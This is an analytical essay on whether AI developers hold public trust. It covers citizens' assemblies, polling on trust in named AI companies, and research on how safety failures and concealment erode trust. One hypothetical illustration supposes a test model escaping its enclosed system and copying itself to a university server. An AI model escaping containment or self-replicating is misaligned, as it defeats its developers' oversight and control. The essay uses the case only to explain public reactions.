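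The argument depends on what the governments want. If a government would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a witness will not change its mind. It may also not believe that racing is dangerous. President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). An assembly might still help by persuading the public that the danger is real, but that would take longer than reassuring governments that already want to stop.

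Members of a citizens' assembly may not need the expertise to tell whether an AI model is safe. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are very good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which does not normally require them to diagnose a technical incident. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 people who would spend three months learning about AI. They would then choose between existing "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, instead of writing their own. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so AI companies could help teach the people who judge their work.

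Values and technical facts are harder to separate when the question is how fast to go. An assembly might decide that no model may carry more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. Someone would then have to judge which models exceed that limit, and the estimates Altman listed at the UN ranged from 0.1% to 12%. The assembly could still decide what should happen when experts disagree this much, for instance by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Altman came close to this position when he said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can control them.

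Past assemblies have had tens or hundreds of members, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could help tens of thousands of people take part. A random sample of 1,000 people could reflect world opinion fairly well, although it would include only about 40 Americans and often nobody from a country as small as New Zealand. Self-selection is probably a bigger obstacle than size to making an assembly representative, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline.

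Using AI to include more people also creates problems. In her August essay, Landemore proposed starting with a global consultation through chatbots, followed by live online discussions, then national assemblies and a global one. She acknowledges that the people who answered a chatbot might not represent humanity, and that the models summarising their answers often have more extreme values than the average person. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them. This reply offers little reassurance when the danger is extinction, because there may be no later generation to make corrections. The consultation would also run on the products of the companies that need permission, so those companies would help set the terms of that permission.

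The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, objects that replacing elections with lotteries would disempower ordinary citizens as well as politicians. This is a serious objection to abolishing a national parliament, but it has less force against a global assembly, since a farmer in Chad already has no vote over American AI companies.

Landemore compares the global AI constitution in her August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the constitution, but governments and companies that violated it would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. She concedes that many countries violate the Universal Declaration every day. It is also hard to see who would cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

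Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* describes many experiments in citizen deliberation on AI but little strategy for turning the results into power. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with support from backers including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, none of which is home to a frontier developer.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary assemblies and more to lasting publics that shape how people act together. A political party or a residents' group can still be active when a company breaks its promise, after an assembly would have disbanded. Voters in Piqua removed three commissioners who had approved a data centre. A global assembly would have a much better claim than those voters to speak for a farmer in Chad, but it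 could not remove anybody from office.

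## What trust in an AI company means and how it is measured

The second premise is that safety failures destroy people's trust in the developer. Testing it would require measuring trust in one company before and after a failure. Pollsters often ask about AI, but many of their questions measure something else, such as whether people like AI or expect it to take their jobs.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

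Much of the research on trust in organisations builds on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. For them, trust means being willing to be vulnerable even to a party you cannot monitor or control. In their model, people judge the other party on three things:

- Ability means having the skills for a particular task. An AI company needs it to stop a model that can write computer viruses from writing them for criminals.
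- Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. A company would show it by making a chatbot less flattering because lonely users were growing dependent on it, even if they then used it less.
- Integrity means keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. A company that has promised to publish its safety tests shows integrity by publishing the bad results too.

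A person's trust depends on these judgements and on her general readiness to trust others. She takes a risk only if her trust is strong enough for the size of the risk, and the outcome then changes her judgements. The same amount of trust may be enough to let a chatbot draft a letter but not manage a pension.

People may also consider a company competent in one field but not in another. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) found that 54% of registered voters named Google as the company they trusted for online search. Only 10% named it as the one they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, though this was the highest share for any of the eight companies listed.

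Some of the polling company Morning Consult's questions fit the 1995 model well, though the company did not design them to test it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the answers of 1,048 American adults who read a list of statements about US AI companies on 6 May 2026. On ability, 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive. On benevolence, 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit harm from their products, and 31% that they put profit above the public good. On integrity, 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and 33% that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns.

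Americans therefore seem to doubt the companies' motives and honesty more than their skill. But low agreement with a positive statement does not always mean distrust. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement.

### Trustworthiness, confidence and reliance

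The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. A company is trustworthy if it deserves trust, even if the public doesn't trust it. She argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. If a developer is careless, the public is better off distrusting it.

Opinion polls can measure only how trustworthy people think someone is, not how trustworthy that person is. On 13 November, for example, YouGov asked Americans to rate the trustworthiness of AI leaders (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI*, 2026). Few respondents can check whether their rating is accurate, since they cannot inspect a company's safety tests or sit in on its meetings.

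The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle, who study responses to risky technologies, separate trust from confidence. In their account, people trust those whose values or intentions seem to match their own, and have confidence in things that have worked before. A woman whose chatbot has translated 500 emails without a serious mistake has good reason to be confident in the next translation, but she has learned nothing from them about whether the company's managers would release a dangerous model to stay ahead of a competitor.

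Confidence is also little help with the most serious risks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no company has a record of building one safely. People who must decide whether to let a company try can rely only on their view of its values and what outside inspectors can tell them.

Reliance requires less than trust or confidence. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that we can rely on people without trusting them, and that the difference shows in how we react when they fail us. Someone who only relies on a chatbot is annoyed when it stops working, but someone who trusted the company with his medical history would feel betrayed if it sold the records.

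### Why people use products from companies they distrust

Somebody can use a chatbot every day and distrust the company that makes it. A programmer can test the code a chatbot writes by running it, so she does not need to believe anything the company tells her. She may find the chatbot useful and still think the company is endangering other people.

Many people judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally but only 42% said it was good for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that people with good personal experiences of AI still worried about its effects on society.

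Morning Consult's tracking polls show that Americans trust ChatGPT more than OpenAI, the company that makes it. Morning Consult asks people how much they trust a brand to do the right thing. It calculates net trust by subtracting the share who answer "not much" or "not at all" from the share who answer "a lot" or "some". In spring 2026, net trust was 18 points for ChatGPT and about 9 for OpenAI. Part of the gap may exist because more people have heard of ChatGPT.

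Many heavy users of AI doubt the information it gives them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of Americans who used AI tools very often thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 43% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

Americans' trust in AI has not risen with their use of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51% in under a year, while the share who trusted its information at least most of the time barely changed, from 22% to 21%. Morning Consult found that chatbot use grew from 31% of Americans in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, while use kept rising.

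Polls taken at a single moment can give the opposite impression. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* describes a British survey from autumn 2026 in which daily users were the only group more likely to view AI companies favourably (41%) than unfavourably (34%). Among non-users, 76% had an unfavourable view. TechRadar suggests that use improves opinion, but people who dislike AI companies may also avoid their products. Use and trust rose together in Japan over the year to April 2026, so the American pattern is not a general rule.

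People use AI products they don't trust, which weakens the third premise, that people withhold cooperation when they lose trust. A developer can keep gaining users while the public distrusts it more, and its managers could mistake that growth for permission to operate.

### Liking AI and expecting harm from it

Pollsters measure at least four things that people often report as one: liking AI, expecting harm from it, trusting the companies that make it, and trusting a named company. Any of these can change without the others changing.

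Americans' opinion of AI can change within weeks. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that change may be chance, but AI was apparently not losing popularity in the autumn after a summer of safety incidents.

Other polls are much less favourable to AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported earlier in 2026 that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters. The two pollsters surveyed different populations, and small changes in wording also matter, since fewer people choose either side when a poll offers a neutral answer. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an August poll by the Pew Research Center also found more scepticism about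 AI than Pew had recorded before.

People can like AI and still want it to slow down. In October, 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Together with the 46% who liked AI in Navigator's poll, this suggests that at least one in ten Americans holds both views.

Expectations of harm depend heavily on which answers the pollster offers. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026 whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. It found that 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in a poll of 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025. The share who expected more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds.

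In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), just 39% said AI does more harm than good. Gallup also let people answer that it does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that. The share who said it does more harm had risen eight points in a year, so both pollsters found an increase, though their totals are 16 points apart.

Neither figure measures trust in a company. A warehouse worker might think a developer is honest and still expect its robots to put her out of work. When Anthropic surveyed Americans about their fears, 64% were worried about job losses, and more people worried about criminal use and surveillance than about AI "going rogue". The fear that developers will lose control of their models is therefore only part of the public's fear of AI.

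### Trust in AI companies as a group

Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, commissioned the largest survey of trust in AI companies. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

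Anthropic counted people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question in the total behind the 15%, so the other 85% did not all express distrust of AI companies. The large sample gives a margin of error of only 0.6 points, but a large sample does not correct for bias in who takes part. People who never go online could not answer, and they may well trust AI companies even less.

Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It chose the questions and published the answers beside its own proposals for regulation, which call for independent safety tests and for government power to block dangerous models. It is unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated in its own favour, because it reported that hardly anyone trusts the industry. The published results cover AI companies in general, so they do not show whether people trust Anthropic.

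Morning Consult ranked the same institutions in the opposite order when it asked Americans which they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28. One reason may be that Anthropic reported only the share of people who trust each institution, whereas Morning Consult subtracted the share who do not. The questions also differ. A person may think that OpenAI uses AI more competently than a government department does, but still not want OpenAI to decide how everyone else lives with AI.

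That second kind of trust is closer to what a social licence requires, because the developer is asking to impose risks on other people. Morning Consult's question is closer to measuring trust in the developer's skill.

Gallup asks about businesses in general, most of which buy AI from other companies. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell most among people aged 18 to 29, from 30% to 20%, and the share of that group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. AI developers could have caused some of this decline, but so could employers that used AI to screen job applications.

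In Britain, 59% of people had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in the autumn 2026 YouGov poll, compared with 50% for big technology companies and 52% for arms manufacturers. Tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in late 2025 that 44% of the UK public trusted technology companies and 89% supported an independent regulator for AI, according to mr-branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). The institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that in an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. These people may accept AI without trusting the companies that make it, as long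 as someone else oversees those companies. This fits Knowles and Richards's argument that public trust in AI has to rest on regulation.

### Trust outside Britain and America

Trust in AI brands is lowest in rich countries, especially English-speaking ones. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries in April 2026. It was 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the previous year, the score rose in most of the countries with comparison figures, including by 11 points in Indonesia, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia.

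Sampling error cannot explain differences this large, but they may exaggerate the real contrast between countries. People in some countries choose the positive end of a survey scale more readily, whatever the subject. If the pollster reached Nigerians mainly online, it will also have missed many of the poorest.

If the figures are roughly right, a developer could lose much of its support in America, where it has its headquarters and main regulators, and keep its support in most of the world. A high score in Nigeria does not show that people there have accepted the risk of a catastrophe, because Morning Consult asked only whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing.

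### Trust in named companies

The fourth premise requires people to tell AI companies apart, because otherwise the loss cannot fall on the one that failed. Morning Consult's figures for March and April 2026 show how many Americans had a view about each of five developers or their products:

| Developer or product | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
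|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

Fewer people trust Anthropic than OpenAI, mostly because fewer have an opinion of it. Among those who have an opinion, about 65% trust Anthropic and 58% trust OpenAI. Low awareness also lowers the distrust figure for xAI, Elon Musk's company. Only 11% of all adults distrust it, but 37% of those who have heard of it do, which makes it the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks.

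People may know a chatbot without knowing who makes it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, 90% had heard of ChatGPT, 83% of Gemini, and 51% each of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Verasight printed each maker's name next to its product, so some respondents may have recognised only one of the two. Respondents also sometimes claim to know things they do not, and researchers at Caltech guarded against this by adding a fictional company to a list of ten real ones. Slingshot Strategies asked people in its May *Focus Poll* (2026) whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, and most knew too little to tell them apart.

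Because few people have settled opinions of AI companies, a company's measured standing can vary between pollsters. Anthropic came 15th out of 100 prominent brands in a reputation ranking that Axios (2026) and The Harris Poll published in May. That same month, Veleonis found that more registered voters viewed Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI negatively than positively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Morning Consult had just found more trust than distrust in three of the four. Veleonis polled 1,566 voters by text message and landline, and asked whether they viewed the companies positively, not whether they trusted them. It also sells advice to companies with image problems, so it has a commercial reason to highlight a crisis of trust.

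The order changes again when surveys ask about executives. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine AI leaders to handle AI responsibly. According to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, compared with about 70% for Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Yet Veleonis's voters viewed Amodei (−33 points) much less negatively than Altman (−51) or Zuckerberg (−66). Some of the young respondents may have known little about Amodei and judged him as they would any technology executive.

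Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that in August Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, and said that good publicity would not end it. The distrust has also persisted despite satisfied customers. RBC-Ukraine's *Не ChatGPT* reports that Claude ranked first among AI tools in YouGov's satisfaction scores, with 56 points to ChatGPT's 46. People who have tried Claude evidently think it works well, but that is a judgement of ability, and the scores don't measure what they think of Anthropic's motives.

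### Whether trust fell after July 2026

Measuring how the safety incidents of July 2026 affected trust in a developer requires asking the same question about that company before and after them. None of these polls allows that comparison. Morning Consult's published figures for named companies end in April. Veleonis released its poll in August but questioned voters in early May, before the incidents. CNBC's poll came out after the incidents, but it covers only people under 35 and its questions are about executives. Navigator's two autumn polls measure how much people like AI in general.

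Anthropic has only one score so far in the annual Axios Harris ranking, because the pollsters did not include it until 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The 2027 edition could provide a second score for comparison.

Even a good comparison would have to account for party politics. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. Morning Consult found that Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from more than 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. A fall in trust between spring and autumn 2026 could therefore continue a decline among Democrats that began before the incidents. Morning Consult polls daily, so its later data could show whether trust in OpenAI dropped within days of the news and whether it dropped among Republicans too.

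## How a safety failure lowers trust

Without before-and-after polls on a particular AI developer, the best evidence on how failures affect trust comes from other industries. Psychologists have asked people how they would react to news about nuclear plants and drug companies, and pollsters questioned the public before and after a scandal at Facebook in 2018. Some of these studies measured attitudes (what people think of a company), while others measured intentions (what people say they will do) or actual behaviour. A failure can change one of these without much affecting the others.

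### Losing trust faster than gaining it

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued that people build trust slowly but can lose it instantly through a single mistake. This is the best-known claim on the subject, and researchers call it the asymmetry principle.

His evidence came from an April 1992 survey in which participants imagined a nuclear power plant in their own community. They considered 45 pieces of good and bad news about it, such as careful training of employees or poor record-keeping, and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. According to the archived description of the survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), they rated each item as though it were the only thing they had heard.

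Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, and good news raised it by 3.07. Trust fell most when the news was that the plant had falsified its records, and rose most when it was that a local board had the authority to close the plant, which is close to giving residents formal power to withdraw a social licence. News of a year without problems raised trust much less than news of the board's authority.

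Slovic thought trust was easier to lose than to gain partly because bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie. Good management is harder to notice because it consists mostly of days when nothing goes wrong. If an AI developer's safety team stops a thousand attempts to misuse a model, the public may hear only about the one it missed.

The survey measured only the attitudes that about 100 people predicted they would have towards a hypothetical plant. The choice of news may also have affected the result. It is hard to think of good news as dramatic as falsified records, so a fair comparison is difficult to design.

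### How earlier opinions affect reactions

Many people already dislike nuclear power. Bad news about a nuclear plant might affect them strongly because it confirms what they think, rather than because bad news always affects people more than good news.

Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, tested this idea in two surveys of attitudes to the nuclear and food industries. People who initially distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. Those with little trust in the nuclear industry found bad news more informative than good news, and rated both as less positive than trusting people did.

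Eiser and White then compared nuclear power with pharmaceuticals, an industry that people viewed less negatively. They wrote six good and six bad pieces of news and told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news again had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, but good news raised trust in the pharmaceutical industry more than bad news lowered it. This suggests that people do not always give more weight to bad news.

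Some of the asymmetry remains, however. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People who were clearly for or against it interpreted news to fit their opinions. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news.

All these studies used imaginary news, but Eiser also has evidence from a real disaster. He and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away had grown modestly. People's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it. Chernobyl was a Soviet plant, so some of them may have thought such an accident could not happen at home. An accident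 at the nearby plant might have changed more minds.

Slovic's claim that people lose trust quickly therefore applies mainly to those who are undecided about a company or already suspicious of it. Many Americans are undecided or suspicious about AI. In Morning Consult's polling, most had no opinion of Anthropic and many had none of OpenAI, so bad news about either company could affect these people more than good news. A developer may be better protected where people like its products. If Nigerians trust ChatGPT as much as the polls suggest, they may excuse a failure that Britons would see as confirming their distrust.

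### Small accidents that cause great alarm

How much an accident frightens people depends only loosely on how much harm it does. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Meanwhile, people took little interest in the well-documented dangers of radon gas in their homes and driving without seat belts.

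Part of their explanation is what they call signal value, the information people take from an event about future dangers. A train crash may kill many people without causing much wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people think it shows that nobody understands the technology or can control it. They then expect more accidents, perhaps worse ones.

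An event can have high signal value without being an accident. Kasperson and colleagues gave examples of news and what people might conclude from it:

- If officials resign over a matter of conscience, people may conclude that managers are hiding the risks.
- If chemicals spread beyond a waste site, people may conclude that the managers have lost control of it.
- If scientists disagree about whether a study is valid, people may conclude that the experts do not understand the danger.
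- If regulators compare a pollutant with other risks and call it very small, people may conclude that they do not care who gets hurt.

A safety failure can lower trust in an AI developer even when it does little harm. Suppose that a model under test breaks out of its enclosed system and copies itself to a university's server, where an engineer deletes it an hour later. The only damage is the loss of an hour of the engineer's time. But if the developer had promised that the model could not get out, people now have reason to doubt the developer's promises about more powerful models. A lorry crash that kills two people does far more harm, but people learn almost nothing new about lorries from it.

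Strong reactions to harmless failures can therefore be reasonable. A risk analyst who counts only deaths and damage would score the escaped model near zero and miss the most important thing about it. But public alarm can also grow for worse reasons. Kasperson and colleagues thought that heavy news coverage could increase fear even when it was accurate, and that public arguments among experts could do the same. During the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

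The 1988 paper set out a framework without testing it, and Kasperson and colleagues said it was too early to know whether it could predict how people would react to a new risk. A related paper, *Social amplification of risk*, examined the social and economic effects of 128 real hazard events, which is closer to measuring behaviour than measuring attitudes. It concluded that media coverage and public perceptions, as well as physical damage, substantially shaped those effects. This supports the general idea but does not show how much of the public's reaction to any one event was about future danger.

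### Mistakes and dishonesty

A safety failure can show that a company could not do what it promised (a competence failure), or that it was dishonest or put its own interest above its stated principles (an integrity failure). Dishonesty is likely to damage trust more.

A single mistake is weak evidence that a company is incompetent, because competent people make mistakes now and then, but honest people seldom falsify records, so even one falsified record suggests that a company is dishonest. Dishonesty also makes a failure harder to put right, because people have less reason to believe a company that has lied when it says it has corrected the problem.

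Slovic's results fit this explanation fairly well. Three of the five most damaging news items were that the plant had falsified its records, that it had covered up a problem and that an official had lied to the government. A serious accident that the staff brought under control did less damage than almost any other bad news on the list. The other two of the worst five were that employees had been drunk at work and that the plant had no adequate emergency plan. Neither involves a lie, but both suggest that managers did not care enough about safety, which people seem to find nearly as hard to forgive.

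Eiser and White tested the effect of concealment more directly. They asked about 60 people how their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant would change after each of eight events. In each event, the managers correctly recognised a danger, correctly judged that there was none, raised a false alarm, or missed a real danger. Each outcome had two versions, one in which the managers were open about what had happened and one in which they were not.

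On a scale from −3 to +3, openness raised trust slightly, by 0.22 points on average, and secrecy lowered it by 0.80. Whether the managers had been right or wrong made no statistically clear difference, mainly because of false alarms. When managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty, trust rose even more than when they were open about a real danger they had detected.

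Trust fell heavily only when managers had missed a real danger and hidden it. It fell much less when they admitted the error, even though they had ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank that then released toxic material. Eiser and White report a similar pattern in experiments on travel vaccines, computer viruses and new medicines.

This study, too, measured attitudes to imaginary events. It also compared hidden errors with admitted ones, which is not quite the same as comparing a lie with an honest mistake. But the public often has to compare hidden and admitted errors, because many scandals begin with a mistake that managers then conceal.

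Openness may raise trust in a company less than secrecy lowers it. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, Conchie and Burns measured 393 student nurses' beliefs about managers and their intentions to trust them. Open communication about risks at work raised the nurses' trust by less than a lack of openness lowered it. Managers who expect the public to reward candour may therefore be disappointed, even if candour is still the safer choice.

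### One failure, reported twice

Suppose a developer sells hospitals an AI system that orders medicines. After an update, the system confuses two drugs with similar names and orders the wrong one for 30 patients. Nurses notice the error in 28 cases, but the other two patients become seriously ill.

On Monday the developer explains that its engineers forgot to test the update on similar names and that it has withdrawn the update. People who read this explanation will think less of the company's ability, at least with medicines. Many will also accept that better tests could solve the problem.

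On Friday a newspaper publishes internal company messages showing that a tester found the confusion before the release and asked for a delay. Her managers refused because a competitor was about to launch a similar product, and they did not warn the hospitals.

The patients are no worse off on Friday than they were on Monday, but readers have learned that the company's managers put a launch date ahead of patients, which is a failure of benevolence. They have also learned that the managers' explanation on Monday was misleading, which is a failure of integrity. Readers may now wonder whether the company has really withdrawn the update.

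The second report has a much higher signal value because it also matters for the developer's other products. If an engineer forgets to test drug names, we learn little about whether the company can stop its chatbot from helping terrorists. But managers who overrule a safety warning to beat a competitor might do the same with any product, including a model far more dangerous than this one.

Ignoring a warning is not always dishonest. If the tester had raised 400 warnings that year and nearly all had been false, the managers might have sincerely believed that this one was false too. That would be a failure of competence. They would still have to explain why they didn't mention the warning to the hospitals on Monday.

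People's earlier opinions also affect how they react. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may have assumed on Monday that managers were to blame, so Friday's report will not change her mind much. An admirer of the company may blame one bad manager. People who had no settled opinion and believed the first explanation are the most likely to change their minds.

The managers might have gained trust by delaying the release and telling the hospitals why, even if the warning had turned out to be false. But a company could not do this every month. Eiser and White tested only single events, and expected people to lose patience with repeated false alarms.

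### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the British political data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The firm had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress in April.

The Ponemon Institute, an American research group, had asked people since 2011 whether they agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting the privacy of their personal information. In 2017, 79% agreed. Business Insider's *Trust in Facebook has spectacularly nosedived after its enormous data breach* reports that 27% of a sample of 3,000 people agreed in the week after the Cambridge Analytica revelations. *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (Lee, 2018) reports that the figure was 28% after Zuckerberg's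 testimony.

This survey is one of the clearest measurements of a company losing trust, because the same organisation asked the same question before and after the scandal. The question was about privacy, so the results do not show that people lost trust in everything else Facebook did. Respondents were also upset that Facebook had not told them about the breach in 2015, so the scandal was about honesty as well as security.

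People's intentions changed much less than their attitudes. Lee reports that 45% of users thought the scandal was unlikely to change how they used Facebook, and another 15% said it would have no effect.

In a survey of 1,000 American users by the research firm Techpinions, 9% said they had deleted their Facebook accounts over privacy concerns (Fortune, 2018). Consumer Reports later found that one in ten account holders had stopped using Facebook after learning about the misuse of data. Both figures are self-reported, and they do not match Facebook's user numbers well. Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Escapes Recent Data Privacy Scandals with Big Profit Gain*, reports that daily users in the United States and Canada rose from 184 million to 185 million in the first quarter of 2018, whereas a 9% fall would have meant losing about 17 million.

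The scandal broke only two weeks before the quarter ended, so these figures could not show its full effect. A year later, there was still no sign that users had left in large numbers. Facebook had 1.45 billion daily users worldwide in March 2018 (Meta, 2018) and 1.56 billion in March 2019 (Meta, 2019). Annual growth had slowed from 13% to 8%, but growth may slow anyway once a service has more than a billion users. The worldwide total could also hide losses in America, where the scandal was especially prominent.

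Investors reacted sharply but briefly. Facebook's shares closed at $185.09 on 16 March, just before the news broke, and The Drum's *Facebook moves on from data scandal as stock reaches all-time high* (2018) gives their lowest price that month as $149.02, about a fifth lower. By 10 May they were back above $185, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018). One fund manager told Bloomberg that he did not see advertisers, who provided nearly all of Facebook's income, backing away. Revenue in the first quarter was 49% higher than a year earlier.

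In July Facebook suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any American company up to then. Proto Thema's *Trust in social media companies falls after Facebook scandal* (2018) presents the loss as part of the fallout from Cambridge Analytica. That is doubtful, because investors had known about the scandal for four months and had still bid the shares up to a record $203.64 earlier that month, on 6 July.

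It is harder to tell how long the public's distrust lasted. Proto Thema also reports a survey from the summer of 2018 in which 49% of American consumers had little or no confidence that Facebook would keep their data secure. This suggests many people were still wary after five months, but the survey's question differed from Ponemon's, so we can't compare the two results to tell whether trust had begun to recover.

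Cambridge Analytica did much worse than Facebook. It filed for insolvency in May 2018 and complained in a statement of public vilification. A political consultancy depends on a small number of clients, and a candidate can easily hire another firm. Someone who left Facebook would have had to persuade friends and family to leave too. People can change chatbots more easily than that, so Facebook's experience may understate how easily AI developers could lose users. A business that has built its software around one developer's model is more like a Facebook user, because switching is harder.

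### Investors and customers after data breaches

Facebook was unusually large and profitable, so its quick recovery might not be typical. Many researchers have studied how other companies' share prices react when the companies announce that hackers have stolen data or broken into their systems. These event studies compare the share price over a few days with what it would probably have been without the news. On average the price falls, but the amount varies widely and the fall may not last.

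*Do security breaches matter?* covers breaches at American companies between 2005 and 2017. Share prices typically did worse than expected just before the media reported a breach and better than expected just afterwards, and the later rise was often larger than the earlier fall. Ford (2023) found only weak evidence that share prices fell after 45 breach announcements by British and other European companies. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found larger falls for companies that society expects to take particular care of private data.

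All three studies measured how investors behaved, and investors trade on expected profits. A small fall in share price therefore suggests only that investors did not expect the public's reaction to cost the company much. The public may still have cared about the breach.

Evidence on customers is scarcer. Ferrari's thesis, *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, used companies' net sales to measure customers' reactions to a breach and found them less negative than investors' reactions. Sales are a better guide to behaviour than surveys, but still a rough one. A company can lose wary customers and still sell more in a growing market, and many customers have contracts they cannot end at once.

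If AI developers' customers behave the same way, a developer could lose a lot of trust before its income fell. But a stolen password mostly endangers its owner, and people may react differently to an AI failure that could kill strangers.

### Demands for regulation

People who keep using a product may still want the government to regulate the company that makes it. In Ponemon's surveys, the share who agreed that the government should regulate Facebook and other internet platforms to protect privacy rose from 40% in 2017 to 54% after the scandal. The share who thought Facebook had a duty to tell them if it lost their data rose from 48% to 73%. People can act on these views by voting, without giving up Facebook.

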